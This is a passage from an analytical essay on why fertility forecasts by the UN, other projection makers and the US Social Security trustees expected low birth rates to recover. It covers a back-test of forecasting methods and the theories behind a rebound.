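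The fixed level also limited the prediction intervals. In the distant future, the 95% interval ran from 1.68 to 2.52 for every country, whatever its current rate, so the model gave a TFR below 1.68 only a one in forty chance. An earlier European project had based its intervals on the errors of past forecasts. For European countries below replacement, its 80% intervals averaged about 1.7 children wide, compared with roughly 0.6 in the new model. Alkema and colleagues defended the narrower range by arguing that past forecasters had greatly underestimated declines and that their own method would have made much smaller errors. That may be true of the declines, but it doesn't show that 2.1 was the right level for fertility afterwards.

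### Country-specific levels

In 2012, the demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu objected to the 2.1 assumption. They argued that it came largely from European experience and that nothing justified applying it to Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The statistical offices there projected lower rates than the UN did, and surveys did not suggest that people wanted many more children.

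Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they changed the model to allow for it. They gave each country its own long-run level and its own ρ, and treated these as draws from a worldwide distribution whose average level could be anything up to 2.1. When they fitted this version to the 21 countries, the worldwide average was almost certainly above 1.6. Most of the forecasts hardly changed. The exception was Singapore, whose long-run level dropped from 2.1 to 1.5. They took this as some support for the critics.

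Singapore was also the only one of the five East Asian economies among the 21. For the other four, the model had no recovery from which to estimate a long-run level, so it relied on the worldwide distribution, which came mostly from Europe. Singapore's own recovery ended too, with its TFR falling from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.87 in 2025, according to IntelliNews. The forecast of 1.5 is for late this century, so it could still prove right, but the rate has been moving away from it.

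The UN adopted country-specific levels, and in 2015 it began publishing official prediction intervals from the model. It has since lowered its expectations for low-fertility countries considerably. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (Ciganda, Morini and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the UN's 2024 revision, countries whose populations have already peaked recover to an average TFR of only 1.4 by 2100. That is well below replacement but still a rise.

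### A back-test of the UN model

Ciganda and colleagues also ran the most thorough recent back-test of the model. They fitted it to data up to 1995, forecast the next fifteen years, and compared the forecasts with what happened, then did the same from 2000 and 2006. The test covered 144 countries and territories, and they also made forecasts from the same data using four other methods.

One of these was a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. It received twelve years of fertility rates at a time, without country names or information about income, education or policy, and had no built-in phases or long-run level. Another method, a spline regression, predicted future fertility from the current TFR and its last three yearly changes, using relationships that could be curved. A linear regression used the same inputs but allowed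 only straight-line relationships. The simplest method extended each country's trend from the previous five to ten years.

The table shows the median error across the 144 populations, as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the actual TFR.

| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Spline regression | 8.30% |
| Neural network | 8.37% |
| UN model | 8.96% |
| Linear regression | 9.71% |
| Trend extrapolation | 12.60% |

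The UN model did well overall. Its median error was 0.173 births per woman. The neural network's error was only about 0.01 lower in a typical population, a difference that could easily be chance. Its prediction intervals were slightly better, scoring 6–7% better on a measure that favours narrow intervals but counts against them when outcomes fall outside.

Trend extrapolation did worst by a wide margin, which counts against critics who think forecasters should simply have extended the decline. This seems to be because a recent trend soon stops being useful for prediction. When Ciganda and colleagues replaced each country's real history with a flat line at its latest TFR and reran the neural network, its errors were about 10% larger in the first two forecast years but almost the same by the fifteenth. In the United States, for example, fertility rose in the years before 2006 and fell for most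 of the next fifteen, so extending the earlier trend would have predicted a rise instead of a fall.

None of the five methods assumed that each country would keep its latest rate. That assumption would have been a useful comparison, and Japan's official forecasters now use something close to it for the long run.

### Where the UN model was too high

Despite the good overall result, the UN model's forecasts were biased upward for countries with low fertility. For the 40 populations with a TFR below 1.5 at the start of at least one forecast period, they were too high by 0.08 births per woman on average, and by 0.12 in the last five years of each forecast. The neural network's errors for this group averaged close to zero.

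The UN model had a similar problem with countries where fertility started between 1.5 and 2.1 children per woman. An 80% interval should leave about 10% of outcomes below it, but almost 20% fell below the model's intervals. By the last five years of the forecasts, these intervals contained only about 63% of outcomes.

In countries at or above replacement level, the UN model's forecasts were instead too low by 0.09 on average, and those of the neural network and the spline were too low by 0.11. The UN model's upward bias therefore appears only in low-fertility countries.

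The record gives some support to a recovery. On average, fertility rose over fifteen years in populations that started below about 1.5 and fell in those that started higher. The turning point was 1.42 in the neural network, 1.53 in the spline and 1.66 in the UN model, which also predicted larger rises below that point. The UN model therefore predicted small increases in countries between 1.5 and 1.66, where fertility fell on average.

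Most of the recoveries were also temporary. By 2006, 55 countries and territories had reached a TFR below 1.5. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but 32 of those 40 are now back below 1.5. More than half of the 55 are at or below the lowest level they had reached by 2006.

The timing of the test made the UN model look better than it would today. Several recoveries peaked in 2015 or 2021, the years when the forecasts from 2000 and 2006 ended. In 60 cases, fertility started below 1.5 children per woman and was higher fifteen years later. It has since fallen below that later level in 51 of these cases, and below its starting level in 31. The UN model followed Romania's recovery more closely than the neural network did. But only 15 populations had a rise that led the UN model to beat the network, and 11 of those rises have since reversed.

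### The failure in East Asia

Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea were the only populations in the test with a TFR below 1.2 in 2006. The UN model, the neural network and the spline all forecast that fertility would rise in these populations, but it fell in all four. Ciganda and colleagues attribute the fall to later and fewer marriages. In much of Europe, couples who married later or not at all often had children anyway, but this was rare in East Asia.

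The neural network's failure is more informative because the network had no built-in recovery. It learned from the data that very low fertility tends to rise. In 2006, nearly all the data on very low fertility came from Europe, and only two populations had ever been below 1.0. A forecaster who removes the long-run level from the UN model can therefore still get a false rebound because of the choice of countries, or because few countries have yet reached such low rates.

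The back-test has some weaknesses. Its three forecast periods overlap, and fertility in neighbouring countries often moves together, so the 144 populations provide much less evidence than 144 independent ones would. Ciganda and colleagues designed the spline after seeing how the neural network behaved on the same history, so the test may overstate the spline's accuracy. They also reran the UN's model with its standard settings instead of scoring the projections the UN published at the time. This tests the method fairly, but leaves out any adjustments the UN's analysts made.

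### Rival world projections

We can compare the neural network and the spline through 2038 with two published projections, one from the UN and one from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD) by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. Of 130 countries and territories, 44 had a TFR below 1.5 in 2023. The projected number for 2038 is 42 in the UN projection, 50 in the spline, 57 in GBD and 58 in the neural network. GBD projects that 24 will have a TFR below 1.3 in 2038, up from 19 in 2023, while the other three project 10 to 12.

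Ciganda and colleagues forecast that few countries will have fertility below 1.3 children per woman. They think this forecast is more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, because so few past recoveries lasted. Very low fertility seems likely to spread further than the UN expects, but how low it will go is much less certain.

There is no comparable back-test beyond 2038, and the main projections use different methods to set fertility after a decline. The Wittgenstein Centre, a research centre in Vienna, asks panels of demographers to choose long-run fertility levels and makes separate projections for people with different amounts of schooling. Its results are close to the UN's. According to Pielke's *Birth Dearth or Baby Boom*, the two have converged since 2013, as the Centre's estimates for 2100 rose and the UN's fell.

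GBD forecasts women's education, access to contraception, deaths of children under five, and population density, then estimates fertility from its past relationship with these four measures. This avoids choosing a long-run fertility level directly, but the result depends on the four forecasts and on the assumption that the past relationship will continue. Critics of an earlier version doubted both, and also questioned its data on current fertility.

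The lowest projection comes from the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026). In *Terra Incognita*, they expect only a small rebound as women stop postponing births. They write that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1", which directly contradicts the original UN equation. Their best guess is that the TFR will be near 1 in East Asia, about 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, and that only very religious societies are likely to sustain 1.8. They say they do not know whether today's lowest rates will recover.

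| Projection | Basis for long-run fertility | World TFR in or near 2100 | World population |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN (2024) | Statistical model with a level for each country | About 1.8 | Peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s |
| Wittgenstein Centre (2024) | Panels of experts | About 1.7 | 9.9 billion in 2100 |
| GBD (2024) | Forecasts of four social and health measures | 1.59 | 2020 version: peak of 9.7 billion in 2064 |
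| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) | Judgements about each region | From about 1 to 1.8, depending on the region | Peak of about 9 billion around 2056 |

Cohen (2020) reported the GBD peak from the version published in *The Lancet* that year, which projected that the population would fall to 8.8 billion by 2100.

### The assumption that separates them

These projections differ most in their assumptions about how fertility changes after it falls below replacement. The assumptions affect more than the countries already below replacement, because in the projections India, Brazil and eventually Nigeria follow a similar path once their own declines end. Small differences in the assumed long-run fertility rate also compound over generations.

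When the GBD forecast appeared in 2020, John Wilmoth, the director of the UN Population Division, gave a reason for expecting fertility to recover somewhat. *World Population Could Peak Decades Ahead of U.N. Forecast, Study Asserts* quotes him as calling it "kind of an extreme assumption" that countries with low fertility would do nothing effective about it for 80 years. This is a reasonable point about politics, but the UN's equation has no term for policy. It projects a rise in any country below its long-run level, whether or not the government acts. Governments that do act may also fail. IntelliNews reports that Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 financial year, after fertility fell to a record low in 2025 despite earlier incentives. Without those incentives, the rate might have been even lower.

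Current births explain little of the disagreement. According to IntelliNews, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found that 37 countries had recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The missing births equal little more than 1% of all births worldwide.

The timing of the recovery matters almost as much as its size. *Peak human*, a magazine editorial, reports that if current trends continued for ten more years before the UN's assumptions took effect, world population would peak at 9.6 billion in 2065 and fall to 8.9 billion by 2100. This shows how sensitive the UN's result is to that timing, but it isn't a neutral alternative, because it relies on trend extrapolation, the method that did worst in the back-test.

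The back-test also gives a reason to be careful with the lowest projections. In countries at or above replacement, where much of the world's future population growth will come from, the three leading models all forecast faster falls in fertility than occurred. Correcting the UN's overly high fertility forecasts for low-fertility countries would lower the projected world population, but correcting the error in these higher-fertility countries would raise it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick reply, in effect, that this pattern has changed, because the recent falls have been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. If they are right, the slow declines of the 1990s and 2000s are a poor guide to future fertility there.

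The UN's intervals have so far not covered this disagreement well. In 2017, the UN projected 11.2 billion people in 2100, with a 95% interval from 9.5 to 13.2 billion, according to Liu and Raftery. Its latest central figure, 10.2 billion, is within that range, but Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak below 9.5 billion.

### After 2100

Most projections stop at 2100, so they do not show what would follow if fertility never rebounded. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears and colleagues (2024) used the cohort-component method to project further ahead, with fertility staying below replacement in some scenarios and recovering in others. They found that if the world population eventually stabilized, its size would depend on when the recovery began.

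At a TFR of 1.5, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. If fertility then returns to replacement, the population eventually stops shrinking, but it does not grow back. A recovery that starts one generation later therefore leaves a permanently smaller population, by about 29%, than an earlier one would.

If fertility never recovers, the world's population keeps shrinking. In that scenario, it would exceed 2 billion for only about 400 years of human history, and four-fifths of all the births that will ever happen would already have taken place. Spears and colleagues attach no probability to this scenario. It assumes that fertility stays below replacement for centuries, and no fertility model has evidence covering nearly that long a period.

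## The theories that predicted a rebound

Forecasters who expected low fertility to recover could cite four theories. In one, modern societies settle at about two children per woman. In another, women were only postponing births. Two more recent theories linked a recovery to very high living standards and to equality between men and women. All four had some evidence behind them, but forecasters who assumed a recovery were choosing them over theories that pointed the opposite way. *Revisiting the J-shape* (Schubert, Dudel and colleagues, 2023) describes two of these. Ron Lesthaeghe and Dirk van de Kaa argued in the 1980s that growing individualism would keep fertility low, and Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues argued in 2006 that very low fertility could become a trap.

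### Demographic transition theory

In demographic transition theory, a society starts with high birth and death rates. Death rates fall first, so the population grows. Birth rates then fall because more children survive, people spend longer in school and incomes rise. In the end, births and deaths are roughly equal again. The American demographers Frank Notestein and Kingsley Davis published the classic versions of the theory in the mid-1940s.

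The theory predicted the decline well. Fertility has fallen in almost every country as living standards have risen. There was much less evidence that fertility would then stay at replacement level. Schubert and colleagues note that neither Notestein nor Davis said it would, although many later readers took that claim to be part of the theory.

A population that survives must have about as many births as deaths in the very long run, because no population can grow forever and one that always shrinks will disappear. This makes the idea attractive, but it gives no couple a reason to have a second child. The causes of the decline also don't stop working at 2.1 children per woman. The economist Gary Becker, for example, argued that women give up more income by having children as their education and earnings rise. That applies to a first or second child as well as to a fifth.

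The historian Simon Szreter criticised the theory in a 1993 article. In a later version, *The Idea of Demographic Transition and the Study of Fertility Change* (2005), he observes that writers used "demographic transition" to mean a theory, a historical model, a predictive model or a description. Some, he notes, used it in several of these senses at once. This made it easy to turn a description of what had happened in Europe into a prediction for the rest of the world without new evidence.

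Szreter also doubted that the theory came from the historical record. As Gilman summarises the 1993 article, European fertility declines varied enormously in timing, speed and pattern. The theory left out this variety, but it fitted a mid-century belief that all societies were becoming like the liberal West. Szreter (2011), in *Theories and Heuristics*, traces the belief to the sociologist Talcott Parsons and compares it to histories that treat the past as a march towards the present. He prefers to start by assuming that there have been many different fertility declines. Researchers might still find a common pattern, but only after studying each decline separately.

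This is good advice for historians, but forecasters have no data on their own country's future, so they have to rely on other countries' experience. That worked reasonably well for the decline in fertility, where the common pattern came from data. Szreter's objection is much stronger for the end of the decline, because UN demographers at first assumed the long-run level of 2.1 children per woman instead of estimating it.

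Forecasters have since moved away from predicting that fertility will converge on the replacement level. Kishenin, Zinina and Maksimova (2024), in *The intensity of fertility decline is increasing worldwide*, report that the main international projections published in 2023 and 2024 increasingly allow for fertility to stay very low. Nater (2026), in *Experts*, reports that two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries with fertility below replacement.

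### The tempo effect

In 1998 the demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed a simple correction for the temporary fall in the TFR that occurs while women are postponing births:

adjusted TFR = observed TFR ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the yearly rise in the mean age at birth, measured in years. If r is 0.2, the mean age rises by two years over a decade, so only eight years' worth of births take place. The observed TFR is then 80% of what it would be without postponement. If the observed rate is 1.3, the adjusted rate is 1.3 ÷ 0.8, or 1.63.

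When the mean age stops rising, r drops to zero and the observed TFR rises to 1.63, although nobody has decided to have more children. The correction also works in reverse. During the American baby boom, women had children earlier, which made r negative and pushed the TFR above the number of children they eventually had.

Demographers usually apply the formula to first, second and later births separately. Third and fourth children tend to be born to older mothers, so if fewer couples have them, the overall mean age at birth can fall even as women have their first child later.

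Sweden in the 1990s is probably the theory's best case. Paul (2026) reports in *The Gender Egalitarian Family Model* that Sweden's TFR fell by more than 0.6 between 1990 and 1999, then recovered quickly and stayed above 1.8 for about a decade. Completed family size hardly changed. Swedish women born in any year from 1940 to 1970 had between 1.97 and 2.06 children on average, so anyone who said in 1999 that the low rate reflected the timing of births was right.

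The theory also did well in the rest of Europe in the 2000s. Gaddy (2021), in *A decade of TFR declines*, calculated that the TFR rose by an average of 0.11 between 2000 and 2010 in 27 highly developed countries, most of them European. In 2012, Bongaarts and Tomáš Sobotka found that little of the European rise remained after they corrected for timing and birth order. Births had recovered mainly because women were no longer postponing them as fast.

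But the formula gives no reason to expect fertility to return to replacement. The recovery ends at 1.63 in the example above, and it might end much lower in East Asia. Kishenin and colleagues cite an estimate that the lowest rates there could stay at 0.6 to 0.8 while women continue to postpone births, and reach only 0.8 to 1.1 once they stop.

The adjusted rate removes a distortion from one year's figures, assuming that women of all ages are postponing births by the same amount. It does not forecast how many children women will have. It cannot show how many childless women will have a baby later, which Japan's official forecasters got wrong in 1992. The result also depends heavily on r. With an observed TFR of 1.3, an r of 0.1 gives an adjusted rate of 1.44, and an r of 0.3 gives 1.86.

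After 2010 the adjusted rate itself began to fall. Gaddy found a decline in 21 of the 23 highly developed countries that had data, and a median change of −0.125 across the group. Postponement could not explain the decline, because the adjustment had already removed its effect.

Birth rates by age also suggest that postponement alone does not explain the decline. If women are only postponing births, rates should fall among women in their twenties and later rise among women in their thirties. This happened in Sweden after the 1990s. Since 2010, however, birth rates among women aged 30 to 34 have fallen by 13% to 26% in all five Nordic countries, and since 2016 they have fallen among women aged 35 to 39 too.

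Changes in the timing of births can also falsely suggest a rebound. Geruso and Spears point out in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026) that policies to encourage births can have large effects on the annual figures without much changing how many children women have over their lifetimes. For example, a baby bonus that persuades couples to have a planned child two years sooner raises the TFR now and lowers it later.

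### Very high development

In 2009 the demographers Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari reported in *Nature* that fertility starts to rise again in the most developed countries. They measured development with the Human Development Index (HDI), a UN score between 0 and 1 that combines life expectancy, education and income per person. *High Development and Fertility* (Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari, 2011) recounts that they used data for 143 countries from 1975 to 2005, both comparing countries with one another and following them over time. Higher development was associated with lower fertility up to an HDI of about 0.86 and with higher fertility above that level, so a graph of the relationship looked like a backwards J.

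In a University of Pennsylvania press release, *Challenging conventional wisdom* (2009), Kohler called this "light at the end of the tunnel" for countries worried about ageing. The paper was more careful about how far fertility would recover, concluding that development was likely to reverse the declines "even if we cannot expect fertility to rise again above replacement levels" (quoted in National Geographic's *Fertility rates climb back up in the most developed countries*).

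In a follow-up using data up to 2008, Myrskylä, Kohler and Billari found that fertility rose with development only in countries with high gender equality, and kept falling in rich countries without it. The increase came mainly from births to older mothers. They also found it in data on cohorts of women, which is some evidence that it was not just an effect of the timing of births.

Critics doubted that development caused the rebound. In 2014 Lesthaeghe and Iñaki Permanyer compared regions within Europe. The north and west were more developed than the south and east and also had higher fertility, which produced a positive relationship across Europe as a whole. Within each half of the continent, however, fertility was no higher in more developed regions, and perhaps lower. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The overall pattern may have come from other differences between the two halves,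 such as family policies or labour markets. Other researchers could not reproduce the rebound after the UN changed the HDI formula in 2010.

Gaddy repeated the test with data up to 2018. The deliberately simple method divided the change in a country's TFR since its HDI passed 0.8, roughly the equivalent of the old threshold under the new formula, by the change in its HDI. For the 27 countries that had passed 0.8 by 2000, TFR rose by 0.052 for every 0.05 added to the HDI in data up to 2010, but fell by 0.025 in data up to 2018. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. Limiting the test to countries with high gender equality did not restore the positive relationship.

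Even the earlier figure would have implied only a small rise in fertility for a country with a TFR of 1.4. Since passing 0.8, the United States has taken about 23 years to add 0.05 to its HDI, and the UK about nine. At the American rate, development would add roughly a twentieth of a child per woman in a generation.

The result changed because fertility fell. After rising by 0.11 in the 2000s, the average TFR in the 27 countries dropped by 0.16 between 2010 and 2018. Apart from Israel, only Czechia and Germany had a notable increase. Gaddy suggested that the global recession that began just before this period may have caused the change. If so, the positive relationship might have returned as economies recovered.

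Myrskylä himself joined Schubert and colleagues in re-testing the J-shape on the American states, with data from 1969 to 2018. States have more in common with one another than countries do, so differences in culture and institutions are less likely to distort the result. The team concluded that the data supported the J-shape, but the support looks thin. When they measured development by how long people live and how equal their lifespans are, fertility eventually turned upwards. But at the highest level of development, one more point on that measure added only 0.0016 children per woman, with an uncertainty range that included zero. With life expectancy alone, the turning point was at about 117 years, and with the HDI there was no J-shape.

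They also found no link between development and fertility in the years after the recession. Myrskylä's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, announced the published study in *Rethinking Fertility Trends in Developed Countries* (2025). The announcement limits the recovery to the years before 2010 and reports that fertility has since fallen in every state, whatever its level of development. Henrik-Alexander Schubert still considers the J-shape hypothesis confirmed. That may be defensible as a description of the past, but the relationship stopped holding within about a year of its publication, so it is not much use for forecasting.

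Marois and Lutz (2026), in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, reject the expectation of a rebound altogether. According to IIASA, the research institute near Vienna where both work, they used data up to 2023 and found that more developed countries tend to have lower fertility. Marois said that this had surprised many demographers. A negative relationship across the world could still hide a small upturn among the richest countries, because poorer countries with large families strongly influence it. Gaddy's test is therefore more direct, and it found no upturn among the richest countries.

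### Gender equality

Peter McDonald, Gøsta Esping-Andersen, Frances Goldscheider and other social scientists had an explanation for why fertility might recover in some rich countries and not others. Goldscheider describes a "gender revolution" in two halves. In the first, women take paid jobs but still do most of the housework and childcare, so many of them have fewer children or none. In the second, men do more at home and governments provide parental leave and daycare. Women then no longer have to choose between a career and a family, and fertility goes up.

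The evidence came largely from comparisons between countries. In the 1960s and 1970s, rich countries where more women had jobs tended to have lower fertility. By the 1990s the pattern had reversed, and the Nordic countries, where women's employment was highest, were the usual example. In 2015 Esping-Andersen and Billari wrote that Scandinavia had reached a "gender egalitarian equilibrium" with high fertility and stable relationships. That year, Goldscheider and colleagues did not expect Nordic fertility to start fluctuating again.

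By then, fertility in all five Nordic countries was already past its latest peak. The table uses figures from Paul to show what has happened since.

| Country | Year of latest peak | TFR in 2024 | Fall since the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 2009 | 1.56 | About 30% |
| Denmark | 2008 | 1.47 | 20% |
| Norway | 2009 | 1.44 | About 30% |
| Sweden | 2010 | 1.43 | About 30% |
| Finland | 2010 | 1.25 | About 30% |

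Completed family size is falling as well. Swedish women born in 1984 had 1.79 children on average by age 40, fewer than any cohort since those born around 1910, who were of childbearing age during the Depression. A team led by Julia Hellstrand, using data up to 2018, projected that average completed fertility would fall from 2.0 to 1.8 in the Nordic countries as a whole, and to 1.6 in Finland. Birth rates have dropped further since then, so these projections may be too high. The Nordic countries show no sign of having become less committed to gender equality.

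Paul, whose article appeared in *Comparative Population Studies* in September 2026, also re-examined the comparison between countries. A well-known graph of 13 countries in 2000 shows higher fertility where more women were employed. When Paul added ten more rich countries, the relationship weakened, and when Paul added South Korea and eight post-communist countries as well, it disappeared. In the data for 2021 to 2023, there is no relationship in the two smaller groups. There is one in the largest group, but only because South Korea's fertility is low enough to tilt the whole trend line. As with the HDI, some demographers had argued since 2004 that the positive relationship came from mixing countries with different histories.

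The demographer Stuart Gietel-Basten replied in the same issue with *Gender Egalitarianism, Fertility, and an Attribution Error* (2026). He grants much of the evidence, and admits that he and many colleagues used to recommend becoming more like Norway or Sweden and may now have "egg on our faces". But he thinks Paul has refuted a "somewhat caricatured" position. In his view, few researchers believed that sharing the housework would bring fertility back to replacement on its own. They pointed to a set of Nordic institutions, including job protection, cheap childcare, parental leave and low inequality. These institutions had purposes other than raising the birth rate, and the main argument for equality at home was that it is fair.

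Gietel-Basten is right that falling birth rates are not a reason to give up on equality. He quotes the Swedish demographer Gunnar Andersson, who says the policies that help Swedes combine work and children are still in place and the decline "is not evidence that the [Swedish] model has failed". This is reasonable, because policies that have not changed are unlikely to have started a decline, and fertility might be even lower without them.

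The reply is weaker as a defence of the forecasts. Esping-Andersen and Billari did write about a new equilibrium, which did not last. Widening the explanation from gender roles to a set of institutions doesn't help either, because if those institutions are intact, they were not enough to keep fertility up. Gietel-Basten himself says some of the earlier expectations "have not, frankly, aged very well".

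Paul's own alternative has a similar weakness. He suggests that fertility would almost surely rise if women came to favour a more traditional division of roles. Gietel-Basten answers that some of the world's lowest birth rates are in societies with strongly patriarchal norms, such as South Korea and Iran.

Surveys of individuals give a more mixed picture. Begall and Hiekel (2025), in *Examining the gender equality fertility paradox in three Nordic countries*, analysed answers from 13,184 people in Denmark, Finland and Norway. The largest group, which held the most egalitarian views, had the lowest intentions to have children. Within that group, however, people who thought their housework was fairly divided wanted children more, according to an MPIDR press release (2025). Haohao Lei of the University of Oxford recently used a different measure of gender equality across countries and found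 results in line with the theory. Fairness at home may well make it easier for egalitarian couples to have children, but that is a much smaller claim than a return to high and stable fertility.

### What went wrong in each case

Forecasters were right about the tempo effect but gave it too much weight. It explained a real fall in the TFR and a real recovery, but it did not explain what happened afterward. Forecasters could have checked every few years whether they were still right to rely on it, because postponed births have to show up among women in their thirties. They should have lowered their forecasts when birth rates at those ages also began to fall.

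The expectation that development and gender equality would raise fertility rested on correlations from a short period. Few countries had reached very high levels of either before the 1990s, so the evidence covered at most a couple of decades. The postponement of births also slowed in many European countries at about the same time, and the TFR rose in all of them. Because these increases were largely a single event, finding them in twenty countries supported the theories much less than twenty independent cases would have.

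It was a mistake to assume that fertility would settle at replacement level, which is only a benchmark. Marois and Lutz call it an artificial construct, since a TFR of 2.1 keeps a population stable only if death rates stop falling. They also doubt that it is a good target. In the passages Nater quotes, they argue that material living standards in rich countries are often highest when the fertility rate is around 1.5 or lower. Their estimate depends on assumptions about the cost of capital and transfers between generations, and other economists may disagree. But even if two children per woman were best for a country, that would not be evidence that people there will have that many.

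Better theory would not have prevented every false forecast of a rebound, since the neural network in the back-test predicted one in East Asia without using any demographic theory. Theory also does not explain why statistical offices kept forecasting an upturn after several earlier predicted upturns had not happened.

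## Institutional incentives and slow revision

A government office may have an incentive to forecast more births. A high fertility forecast makes a pension system look affordable, and a steady one saves the office from having to explain a revision. Critics often suspect such motives but find them hard to prove, because a forecaster who shades a number upward can publish the same figure as one who honestly expects a recovery. The best-documented case is Social Security, the US public pension and disability programme, where researchers have interviewed people involved in the forecasts.

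### How fertility affects the deficit

Social Security pays benefits mainly from a tax on current workers' earnings. A child born in 2026 will start paying the tax in the 2040s and may not claim a pension until the 2090s. A higher fertility assumption therefore adds many taxpayers but very few pensioners to a 75-year projection.

Each year the programme's trustees report to Congress on the actuarial deficit, the gap between costs and income over the next 75 years. They express it as a share of taxable payroll, the total earnings on which workers pay the tax. In 2026 the trustees cut their long-run level for the total fertility rate (TFR) from 1.90 to 1.75. This cut added 0.33% of taxable payroll to the deficit, and newer birth data brought the total effect of fertility to 0.35%, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees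 Report* (2026). The deficit rose from 3.82% to 4.42%, its highest since 1977. Lower fertility explains more than half of the increase, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026).

The new level is still well above the current TFR, which the actuaries estimate at 1.59 for 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes its own projections for Congress, expects a TFR of 1.53 from 2035, and the Census Bureau's 2023 projections show it declining to 1.55 by 2100. If each 0.1 reduction in the assumed TFR adds about as much to the deficit as it did in the latest cut, using the CBO's figure would add roughly another 0.5% of payroll.

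The date when the trust funds run out gets much of the public attention, but fertility makes almost no difference to it. That date stayed at 2034 in the 2026 report, and *Social Security Actuarial Status* (Social Security Administration, 2026) notes that the fertility change has very little effect in the near term. A high fertility assumption would therefore be almost no use to an official who wanted to postpone the date, but quite useful to one who wanted to reduce the tax rise or benefit cut needed to balance the programme over 75 years.

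### Who chooses the long-run level

Social Security's trustees are the secretaries of the Treasury, Labor, and Health and Human Services, the head of the Social Security Administration, and two members of the public. They have the final say over the assumptions, while the agency's Office of the Chief Actuary advises them, drafts the report and runs the models (Meyerson, 2015, *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security*). But Charles Blahous, a former public trustee, writes in *The Social Security Trustees’ Respectable Projection Record (Part 1)* that the trustees normally accept the chief actuary's recommendations unless they agree among themselves to do something else. Every four years a technical panel of outside economists, actuaries and demographers reviews the assumptions, but it can only advise.

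The table compares the trustees' central assumption with the TFR in the year before each report, using the latest estimates.

| Trustees' report | Long-run TFR | Year reached | TFR in the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.00 | 2056 | 1.64 |
| 2023 | 2.00 | 2056 | 1.65 |
| 2024 | 1.90 | 2040 | 1.60 |
| 2025 | 1.90 | 2050 | 1.60 |
| 2026 | 1.75 | 2050 | 1.59 |

The trustees lowered their assumed long-run total fertility rate to 1.95 in 2020 but returned it to 2.00 a year later. In the Social Security Administration's *2021 OASDI Trustees Report*, they explained that they expected fertility to end up close to its average since the baby boom. Even the most pessimistic of their three scenarios had a long-run rate of 1.70, higher than the actual rate in 2020.

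How optimistic a projection is depends on how fast fertility rises as well as on the long-run level it reaches. In 2021 the trustees also adopted a new method, based on cohorts of women, that delayed the recovery by 25 years and so increased the deficit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2021). In 2024 they lowered the long-run level to 1.90 but assumed fertility would reach it 16 years sooner. The faster rise largely offset the lower level until the end of the next decade, according to the Concord Coalition's *2024 Trustees’ Reports* (2024). A year later the trustees delayed the date by ten years.

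The technical panels were not much more accurate. The 2015 panel recommended 1.90, which the trustees did not adopt until 2024. But the TFR that year was 1.84, so the panel was also predicting a rise. By 2019 the rate had fallen to 1.70, and that year's panel recommended 1.95.

### The trustees' reasons for the 2026 cut

In their 2026 memorandum, the trustees attributed the lower figure to continued low birth rates, less immigration from countries with higher fertility, more effective birth control, and changes in how people form families and whether they want children. Surveys also showed that women, especially those under 25, expected fewer births. But part of this drop may be due to the survey format, because the latest survey was the first that people could complete online, and online respondents tended to expect fewer children.

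The trustees still expect a rise because birth rates have mostly been increasing among women over 30. They think the steep fall among women aged 20 to 24 could partly reflect women postponing births. They also think American fertility is unlikely to stay as low as in some other rich countries, citing economic, demographic and cultural differences.

The new birth figures cannot explain the size of the cut. Between the 2024 and 2026 reports, the trustees lowered the assumed long-run TFR by 0.15, while the actual TFR went from about 1.60 to 1.59. Immigration policy and the surveys had changed more, but the trustees were probably also responding late to evidence they already had. In a 2024 passage that FEDweek quotes, they called their previous cut "an incremental lowering". If they already expected long-run fertility below 1.90, they were spreading the bad news over several reports, but they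 may simply have thought that 1.90 was right.

### The 2015 study of bias

Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, compared the Social Security trustees' past forecasts with what happened. They used financial forecasts from reports published between 1978 and 2013 and demographic forecasts from 1982 onwards. Until about 2000, the financial forecasts erred in both directions. After that, nearly all of them made the trust funds look healthier than they turned out to be. Forecasts of the programme's cost five years ahead were too high by an average of 0.10% of taxable payroll in reports up to 1999, but too low by an average of 1.38% in later ones.

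Most of their demographic evidence is about life expectancy. In every report after 2000, the trustees underestimated life expectancy in 2010, and the true figures fell outside the range between the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios.

The evidence on fertility is much thinner. The 2010 report overestimated that year's TFR by 0.15, or about 315,000 births. Kashin and colleagues argue that the recession of 2007 to 2009 cannot explain this, because it reduced fertility by about 5% and the error was 8%. But by their own figures, the recession explains more than half of the error. The final birth data in the 2010 report also ended in 2006, just before fertility began to fall, so this error is a poor example of bias.

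To explain the pattern, Kashin and colleagues interviewed many people involved in the forecasts and in Social Security policy, and kept their names confidential. A companion paper, *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts* (2015), gives their account. They assume that the actuaries acted in good faith. After about 2000, conservatives wanted to replace part of the system with personal savings accounts, many liberals wanted to keep or expand it, and both sides used the forecasts to argue their case. Kashin and colleagues think the actuaries responded by resisting change in general, including changes that the data justified.

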